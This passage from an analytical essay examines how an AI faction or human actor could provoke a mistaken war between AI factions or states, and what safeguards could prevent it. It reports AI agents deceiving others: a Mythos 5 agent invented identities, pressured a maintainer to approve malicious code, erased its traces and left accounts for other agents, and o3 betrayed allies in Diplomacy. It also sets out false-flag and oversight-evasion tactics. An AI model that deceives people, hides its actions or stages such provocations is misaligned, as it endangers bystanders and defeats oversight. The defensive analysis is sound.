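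The plan must also be worth more to C than any alternative. If G − H is 60 and D is 10, the same q and d give C an expected gain of 6 and an expected loss of 5, so the plan is worth 1. If trading with A would bring C 3, C should trade instead.

The formula describes what a well-informed C would do, but C has to guess all five quantities. It might not know how suspicious A is or how well B monitors its own servers. If C thought q was 0.6 when it was really 0.1, it could start a plot it should have rejected. The more factions there are, the more likely it is that at least one makes such a mistake. If each of 20 factions had an independent 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 33%.

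### What language models can do in games

An AI system might be able to turn two others against each other without being inclined to. Games are better evidence of ability than of inclination, because their rules or the researchers' instructions usually supply the motive.

Duffy and colleagues tested persuasion in a Diplomacy position where all six other powers considered Turkey an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to improve these relationships in a single round of negotiation, and the prompt suggested turning the other powers against each other. They also told it which method to use each time. Lies improved another power's attitude at least slightly in 11% of cases, and messages that pretended to contain a binding command from an administrator did so in 31%.

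Mistral Small played all the targets, so the result may not apply to more capable ones. The researchers also measured only whether the other powers became less hostile to Turkey. A provocateur would have to make two of them fight each other, which is probably harder.

In a separate analysis, Duffy and colleagues counted broken promises by four models over eight games each. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51%. These figures probably overstate deception, because a model could also break a promise by failing to act, and models in the main benchmark often gave orders that the game rejected as invalid. The four models broke 66% to 76% of their promises of military support, but only 10% to 30% of their promises of neutrality, which a player can keep by doing nothing.

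One game came closer to what C would have to do. Firstpost reports that OpenAI's o3, which it calls ChatGPT 3.0, persuaded Anthropic's Claude to abandon its ally, Google's Gemini, by suggesting a four-way draw. o3 then betrayed Claude, eliminated it and won. According to Xataka On, o3 created "parallel realities" for different players, while Claude 4 Opus refused to betray others even when this guaranteed its defeat.

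The contrast suggests that models differ in how readily they deceive, at least in a game that rewards it. *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025) notes that behaviour that would count as scheming by a single agent may overlap with legitimate persuasion when several agents interact. Players in Diplomacy expect to be lied to, so o3's lies are little evidence of what it would do where nobody had accepted deception as part of the rules.

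Deception also becomes less effective with use. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects professional players' accounts of two Diplomacy systems that Meta introduced in 2022. According to one account, a player should lie sparingly because each lie makes others less likely to trust that player later. C might therefore have to behave honestly for a long time before telling its one important lie.

*Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) reports that models' difficulty with deception and persuasion still limited communication between them. The models in all these Diplomacy games date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be considerably better.

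Games with hidden roles test something closer to a false flag. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has language models play Among Us, in which secret impostors kill crew members. When a player reports a body, the survivors discuss what happened and can eject someone they suspect. An impostor benefits if the crew ejects an innocent player. But the crew knows there is an impostor, whereas A may not know that C exists.

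### False identities in a cyber test

Evidence about inclination has to come from agents that nobody told to deceive. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found such evidence in one of its own evaluations. It ran a difficult hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times, using agents built on seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

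In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

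Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concludes that it did so because deception seemed useful for solving the challenge. This supports part of the argument about C, since an agent with a difficult enough goal may invent false identities without being asked.

The agent also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them. An investigator who assumed that each account belonged to only one agent would have misattributed some of the later agents' actions.

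The case is much weaker evidence that an AI system would provoke a war. The agent used invented identities, so it was not framing a rival, and it was seeking approval for its code rather than a fight between two other parties. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off filters that normally block misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to think it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although agents misbehaved in some runs without this fault. According to the technical report, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

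The incident also counts against the premise that C would escape discovery. The agent used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and the Tor traffic set off AISI's alarm. But AISI was monitoring its own systems and had much better access to the evidence than an outside victim would.

### People who set AI factions against each other

The argument is easier to make in some ways if the provocateur is human, because no AI system has to have war as a goal. A and B would not have to disobey their principals either. Hammond and colleagues note that AI agents can come into conflict even if each is aligned with its own principal, if the principals' interests diverge.

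People may also find it easier to imitate one of the factions. Someone who works for B's developer might have real credentials for B's systems and could order its agents to attack A. The logs, tools and model would all be genuine. Even an intercepted order, which C would find hard to fake, might be real but come from the wrong person.

They could also use AI agents as instruments. In *Persuasion from Within* (2026), researchers place a malicious agent in a group that is trying to agree on an answer. They instruct the agent to hide its aims, break up any consensus and deepen existing splits. Such instructions are easy to write, but dividing a group over a quiz question is far from starting a war.

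The formula also applies to people, but its variables take different values. H is small for a criminal group that owns no data centres and large for a company that rents its computers from the same provider as A. For the people who gave the orders, D could include prison, though a government might be able to protect them or use criminals to hide its role.

The evidence for a human provocateur is better than the evidence for an AI one. Olympic Destroyer shows that people plant false evidence in cyberattacks, and the attack on the Indian Parliament suggests that some will try to inflame a conflict between others. Neither case involved AI factions, and a plan that worked on governments might fail against systems that read their logs more carefully or react differently to threats.

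### An AI system that provokes a war between states

In the opposite variant, an AI system provokes a war between two governments. Singer (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that political leaders will never let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. He cites an American law and a 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, but relies mainly on the leaders' own interests, since he thinks no leader would give up the most important decision of their life.

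He may be right about this, but a provocateur needs only to persuade the people who control the weapons. Singer himself warns that AI could make those people more likely to choose war. He says deepfakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. He also expects new manoeuvring missiles to cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than 10.

In *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, Johnson (2022) tells a fictional story in which people authorise every strike. A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese drone vessel, and bots, deepfakes and false-flag operations worsen the crisis. American and Chinese advisory systems each treat the other side's preparations as a threat and recommend stronger measures. The American system recommends a limited nuclear strike 85 minutes after the collision. Johnson does not say who was behind the false flags. Afterwards,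 neither government can reconstruct why its system gave that advice.

A provocateur might be able to cause a war between great powers by drawing them into a smaller one. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines how smaller wars could draw in great powers. Its model multiplies the rate of smaller wars by the chances that great powers join on opposite sides, that the conflict escalates and that attempts to calm it fail. If a provocateur could raise each of these three chances by a quarter, the risk would almost double. It would also have many wars to exploit, since researchers counted 61 conflicts involving states in 2024, the most in records going back to 1946.

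No smaller war led to a direct war between the superpowers during the Cold War. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to careful management, which relied on direct communication and having hours to decide. They think AI could weaken these safeguards by speeding up decisions and spreading false information, but could also help governments verify events and manage crises.

An AI system might want such a war in order to gain power. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that states in a conflict could hastily deploy poorly controlled AI systems and give them more authority, though they call this part of their analysis speculative. A system that wanted more freedom could therefore benefit from a crisis that destroyed neither state.

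It would struggle to keep the war that small. A nuclear exchange could wipe out the data centres, power stations and chip factories it depended on, along with the people who keep them running. H could then exceed any possible G, so even a provocation certain to succeed would not be worthwhile. An AI system that understood this would have reason to provoke a limited crisis at most, but it could misjudge where the crisis would stop.

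## What could prevent a mistaken or provoked war

A goes to war by mistake only if it believes the wrong explanation for its loss and acts before it discovers the error. It could protect itself by improving its evidence or by making sure it can wait safely. Researchers and governments have proposed ways to do both, but an attacker could exploit several of them.

### Signatures and agent identifiers

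A digital signature can show which agent sent a command. It depends on a pair of linked numbers called keys.

1. B's agent keeps one key secret, and B publishes the other.
2. The agent uses its secret key and the exact text of a command to compute a signature.
3. A checks the signature with the published key. The check fails if somebody has changed the command or signed it with a different secret key.

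*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving an ID to each running copy of an AI system. The ID would contain or link to information such as past incidents and the IDs of any agents that created that copy. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, an agent makes scam phone calls through many sub-agents, which may run at different companies. Police could follow the linked IDs from one call back to the first agent and its user. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) similarly proposes identifiers that connect an action to the agent and its user, developer and deployer.

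IDs would help A most if B's agents had done the damage by accident, because those agents would have had no reason to hide. IDs would also help expose an intruder, whether criminals or C, that had stolen B's password but not its secret key.

A valid signature proves only that the signer had the key. A thief who copied B's key could sign commands that passed every check, and A might trust those signatures more than any other evidence. Chan, Kolt and colleagues warn that people who rely too heavily on IDs could accuse innocent users, who may lack the expertise to point out flaws in the system. They think investigators should probably not treat an ID as conclusive.

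B could make theft harder by keeping the key in a chip that signs commands without revealing the key. It could also replace the key every day, so a stolen copy would soon be useless. But B could attack A and then claim somebody had stolen its key. A should give that claim little weight unless B reported the theft before the attack.

A missing signature is weak evidence about who attacked. Suppose A thinks that B and an outsider are equally likely to have attacked, that B would sign a deliberate attack only 5% of the time, and that an outsider without B's key could never sign as B. If A finds no signature, the probability that B attacked falls from 50% to just under 49%.

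A could make signatures more useful by having its data centres reject unsigned commands. An attacker would then need a key or a flaw in the software that checks signatures, and A could focus on finding out which one the attacker had used. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares linking agents to legal identities with car registration. A driver planning a robbery can remove the number plates, but the car would be stopped if every road had a gate that opened only for registered cars.

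Companies already sell some of the necessary tools. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists products such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, but concludes that existing products and protocols do not settle who is legally responsible for what an agent does. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no technical standard covers the whole process by which people and agents delegate tasks. A might therefore learn which agent acted without learning who authorised it.

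IDs also create a new danger for the agents that carry them. Chan and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that leaked activity records could help attackers find valuable agents and learn which services they use. C could use such records to choose a night when B's agents would already be working on A's network.

### Records that an agent cannot rewrite

OpenAI's agents altered some of their own logs during the attack on Hugging Face, so a log is much better evidence if the agent it describes cannot edit it. B could send each entry to a separate machine that accepts new entries but never changes old ones.

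B could also prove later that it had not itself changed the log. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and even a small change to the file produces a different hash. If each entry includes the hash of the previous one, nobody can alter an old entry without changing every hash after it. B could give the latest hash to an outside party every hour. The hash would reveal nothing useful about B's activities, but B could not rewrite earlier entries without being caught.

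These records could help A recognise an accident. If the cooling failed at 2:10 and B's agents sent their first command at 2:14, the command did not cause the failure. The records could also help A tell an ordered attack from a blunder. Chan, Wei and colleagues describe oversight layers, software that pauses an agent before a risky action so that a person or a trusted program can step in. Such software could record whether anyone had approved the deletion of A's files.

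The records would still omit anything that happened elsewhere. B's leaders could give an order by another route, or an agent could act through a machine that kept no log. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that agents may be able to coordinate through messages that look harmless even to an observer who reads them all. A clean log is therefore only modest evidence of innocence. If A treated it as proof, better records could encourage attacks, as some of the improvements in attribution studied by Baliga and colleagues could.

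### The hotline and the duty to report

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963, the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, known as the hotline. It carried typed messages rather than speech, which gave each side time to translate and think before replying.

The hotline helped prevent a possible misunderstanding in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. Planes and torpedo boats attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, in the eastern Mediterranean, and officials in Washington did not know at first who was responsible. Israel then said its forces had attacked the ship by mistake. The United States was sending carrier aircraft towards the *Liberty*, and the Soviet Union might have thought they were joining the war. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes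 were going only to investigate.

A line is of little use if neither side knows when to use it. In September 1971 the two governments agreed to notify each other immediately of certain events if these could lead to nuclear war:

- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion;
- unidentified objects on their missile warning systems;
- signs of interference with those systems or their communications.

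They also promised to give notice of planned missile launches that would go beyond their own territory in the other's direction.

The word "unexplained" meant that a government did not have to establish the cause of an incident before reporting it. The duty to report interference could also have helped against a provocateur that tampered with a warning system. If A and B had a similar agreement, A would tell B about the suspicious commands while still unsure what they meant, and B might discover that somebody had stolen its account.

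In 1973 the two governments went further and promised urgent consultations whenever a nuclear war seemed possible, including one that grew out of a conflict between other countries. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated the agreement for the United States, doubted it had been worth the effort.

Notification can also fail inside the government that receives it. In January 1995 Norway told Russia that it was about to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase.

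### The US-China channel for AI incidents

American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency line for AI as early as 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the 2024 talks in Switzerland went badly. The Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, later said that China naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Interest revived in 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

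In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said a separate dialogue on AI would meet by November.

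The two governments still had to decide how the channel would work. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, one investor asked whether the agreement would define an "incident" and who would sit at each end of the line. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely reason to use it. Each government would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

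Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that incidents could be accidents during AI research or deliberate attacks. A victim often cannot tell which it faces, so the channel would be most useful if it also covered unexplained incidents, as the 1971 agreement did.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details about the guardrails or when the two governments would negotiate them.

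Even when a communication channel works, the people at each end can share only what they know. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Washington might have honestly but wrongly denied it to Beijing, because OpenAI did not yet know what its agents had done.

### Why A should believe a suspect

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, thinks it is unclear how either government could assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack. A would have the same problem reassuring B, because a guilty A could also deny the attack or call it an accident.

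A message is more convincing if it contains something that A can check. President Johnson's message in 1967 described what the American planes would do, so the Soviet Union could check whether they did it. Similarly, before A reveals which commands it has found, B could list the ones that its agents sent. However, an innocent B that knew nothing about the attack could not supply such a list, so A should not treat B's silence as an admission of guilt.

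The timing of a message also matters. Suppose A thinks a blunder by B's agents and an ordered attack are equally likely. In 40% of real blunders, B would report the blunder before A asked, and in 10% of ordered attacks, B would send the same message as a cover story. An early report would then raise the probability of a blunder to 80%. But if attackers learned that A believed early reports and sent them as often as honest parties, an early report would not change A's estimate.

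B could make its message harder to imitate by taking a step that an attacker would want to avoid. For example, it could suspend its agents and let inspectors examine its machines while A still had the means to retaliate. An attacker could do this too, but would give up much of what it hoped to gain.

C might interfere with the conversation by blocking the line or sending false messages in B's name. Signatures help against false messages as long as B's key is safe. B's real messages could also be dangerous to an AI system. Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that worms aimed at AI agents could spread through the channels agents use to communicate. A hostile B might therefore use the hotline to take control of A's agents. A could reduce this risk by accepting only a small set of fixed messages, such as "our agents are not responding to orders", though B could then explain much less.

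Generous and colleagues recommend confidence-building measures about how states deploy AI and what it can do, along with clear norms on attacks against AI infrastructure. They accept that such measures are imperfect. The advantage of these measures is that A and B could agree on them in peacetime, before either loses a data centre.

### Investigating together

The Hugging Face case shows the value of pooling evidence, because each company had clues that the other lacked. Pooling is especially useful when a provocateur attacks A through B, because the traces of the break-in may be on B's machines.

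But B could tailor its evidence to fit A's. Hashes offer a partial solution.

1. A and B each collect their evidence and send the other a hash of it.
2. Both then reveal the evidence.
3. Each recalculates the other's hash. If it does not match, the other side changed its evidence after the exchange.

B could still fabricate evidence before sending its hash, but it would have to guess what A had found.

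Independent investigators can establish more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's 2026 proposal, made after it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst in depth, with outside researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The investigators would read complete transcripts, interview staff, search the training data and rerun the models in similar situations.

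Running the models again could help A distinguish a blunder from an order. If copies of B's agent repeatedly deleted other parties' files when told only to free up storage, A would have good reason to believe that nobody had ordered the damage. If they never did, B's explanation would be less plausible, although the original agent might have received unusual instructions or met conditions that the investigators could not recreate.

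Such access requires both sides to give up secrets. B would have to let outsiders use its unreleased models, which a rival might want to steal. A would have to reveal how it watches its network, and B could use this to avoid detection next time. A trusted intermediary could limit what each side reveals by answering narrow questions, such as whether any of B's agents had contacted a particular server that night. Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest that an intermediary could keep a record of who is behind each agent and reveal it only when necessary, much as internet providers identify customers for criminal investigations.

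A and B would also need to know that the investigator was honest and competent. Chan, Wei and colleagues cite the case of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. C might offer to act as the investigator, or submit many false reports to distract the real investigators.

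METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, which may be longer than A has. It suggests that a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. Before deciding whether to strike, A needs to know whether B ordered the attack. It can investigate other questions later, such as why B's training produced a careless agent.

### Surviving long enough to find out

Backups can protect A even if they don't help it identify the attacker. In the earlier example, A loses its four remaining data centres in twelve days, two days before its inquiry ends. With a fifth data centre, A would last fifteen days and could still act on the findings. Better defences would also give A more time. If each attack took six days instead of three, the four data centres would last 24 days.

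A could also undo some of the damage. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* counts disaster recovery as an important part of cyber defence. Chan, Wei and colleagues propose rollbacks, tools that restore a system to an earlier state or cancel what an agent did. Rollbacks cannot repair burnt-out machines, and B may supervise its agents less carefully if someone else can reverse their mistakes.

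A limited response can stop an attack without punishing anyone. Suppose A can suspend B's account, and that doing so gains A 5 if someone was using the account to attack and loses A 2 if not. By the formula for the retaliation threshold, A should suspend the account if it is more than 2/7, or 29%, sure that the account was used in the attack. A does not need to know whether B, a criminal or C was using it, whereas a strike on B would require A to be 80% sure that B was guilty.

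Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest agent channels, which are separate connections for AI agents. A service could close its agent channel while people continued to use the service. A could do this to shut out all agents if it did not know which were dangerous. C could exploit this by staging small attacks until A had cut off its peaceful partners. If those partners ran power grids or hospitals, people would suffer too.

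A rule against automatic retaliation would prevent A from striking within minutes of a false alarm. In 2024 the United States and China agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. A broader rule could require a minimum delay before any retaliation and approval from a person or several independent AI systems. B would have trouble checking that A followed such a rule, because A could switch automatic retaliation back on by changing its software.

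### Does restraint invite attack?

If B knows that A will wait two weeks before it strikes, B may use that time to destroy A's ability to strike. Suppose B would gain 50 from an attack and lose 100 if A retaliated against it. If A always struck at once, it would correctly blame B 60% of the time, so B would expect to lose 60 to retaliation and would not attack. If A waited, it would correctly blame B 90% of the time but would have only a 50% chance of still being able to retaliate. B would then expect to lose only 45, which is less than it would gain by attacking.

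Suppose backups raise to 80% the chance that A can still retaliate. B now expects to lose 72, more than if A struck immediately. With these numbers, waiting deters B better than an immediate strike whenever this chance is above two-thirds. A should therefore build its backups before it promises to wait.

Limited responses involve a similar trade-off. In Baliga and colleagues' model, a milder weapon can weaken deterrence. A could reduce this danger by treating the suspension of B's account as a protective measure and keeping the option to retaliate later.

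A and B might also try to hold each other to an agreement not to attack before an inquiry has finished. Chan, Wei and colleagues discuss smart contracts, programs on a shared ledger that carry out an agreement automatically. Each faction could pay a deposit that it would lose if it broke the agreement. But such programs need reliable information about events outside the ledger, in this case about who attacked. The program could therefore make the same error as A, and C could make B lose its deposit by attacking in B's name.

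### Remedies for AI factions outside human control

A faction can build backups and delay its own retaliation without human institutions or even an agreement with its rivals, and self-interest might be enough to make it do both. An innocent B would also have reason to sign its commands and protect its logs, because doing so might save it from a mistaken strike. C would have no such reason, and signatures help much less if only a few factions use them.

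Hotlines and shared investigations require cooperation but not necessarily a court. Two factions could set them up because neither wanted an accidental war. They would still need an investigator that both trusted, and people could fill this role if the factions considered them neutral. But people might have mixed feelings about improving relations between powerful AI factions. Chan, Wei and colleagues point out that cooperation between agents could come at the expense of those outside the group, including people.

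Other remedies depend heavily on human institutions. An ID that leads to a company is useful partly because a court can make the company pay or hand over its records. A faction that runs its own models and answers to nobody may have no company behind it. In their 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues did not work out how IDs would operate for AI systems without an outside deployer. Banks, cloud providers and other services could refuse to deal with agents without IDs, but this would have less effect on a faction that controlled its own computers and power supply.

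Generous and colleagues doubt that deterrence would work against a powerful AI system outside human control. Once it could copy itself and secure its own computing power or energy, sanctions, legal liability and even military force might stop working. They recommend close monitoring and specialist teams prepared in advance. These steps might help people contain such a system, but they would not help A determine whether B had attacked it. Human institutions would therefore do the most good by acting while AI systems still depend on people for electricity, chips and legal standing.

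### Applying the remedies to A's lost data centre

Suppose A had prepared before the night it lost its data centre. Its remaining sites reject unsigned commands, an outside party holds hashes of A's and B's logs, and A has a fifth data centre in reserve.

In the first few minutes, A suspends B's account and moves its work to the other sites. It tells B in a fixed message that it has found unexplained commands and has not decided who was responsible.

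A then compares the times in the protected logs. If the servers failed before the first suspicious command, A looks for a faulty update or a broken cooling system. Suppose the commands came first and clearly caused the failure. This rules out an accident and leaves four explanations, which A considers equally likely.

The commands have valid signatures from B's key. A blundering agent would almost always have signed them. B would usually have avoided signing a deliberate attack, though it might have signed one to make it look like a blunder. Criminals or C would have had to steal the key to sign them.

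| Explanation | Chance of a valid signature | Probability after finding it |
|---|---|---|
| B ordered the attack | 20% | 11% |
| B's agents blundered | 90% | 50% |
| People attacked with B's key | 30% | 17% |
| C attacked with B's key | 40% | 22% |

The percentages are invented, but they show why evidence that leads straight to B can make an ordered attack less likely. A next asks B for its records. If the protected log contains an order, issued earlier that night, to free up storage, a blunder becomes much more likely. If it shows that an unknown machine used B's key, suspicion shifts to criminals or C. If B refuses, that counts somewhat against it, but B might only be protecting its secrets.

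If the records do not settle the matter, A and B can appoint investigators. The investigators have two weeks before A's reserves run low, even if the attacks continue. A retaliates only if, after the inquiry, it is more than 80% sure that B gave the order.

C could defeat the inquiry by stealing B's key and erasing every trace of the theft. A might then never learn who attacked it, but it would still have no good reason to strike B. A guilty B could exploit the same caution. If B always signed its attacks to make them look like blunders, the probability that it had ordered this one would rise from 11% to about 38%, which is too low to justify retaliation. A could still demand that B pay for the damage, because B was responsible for both its agents and its key.
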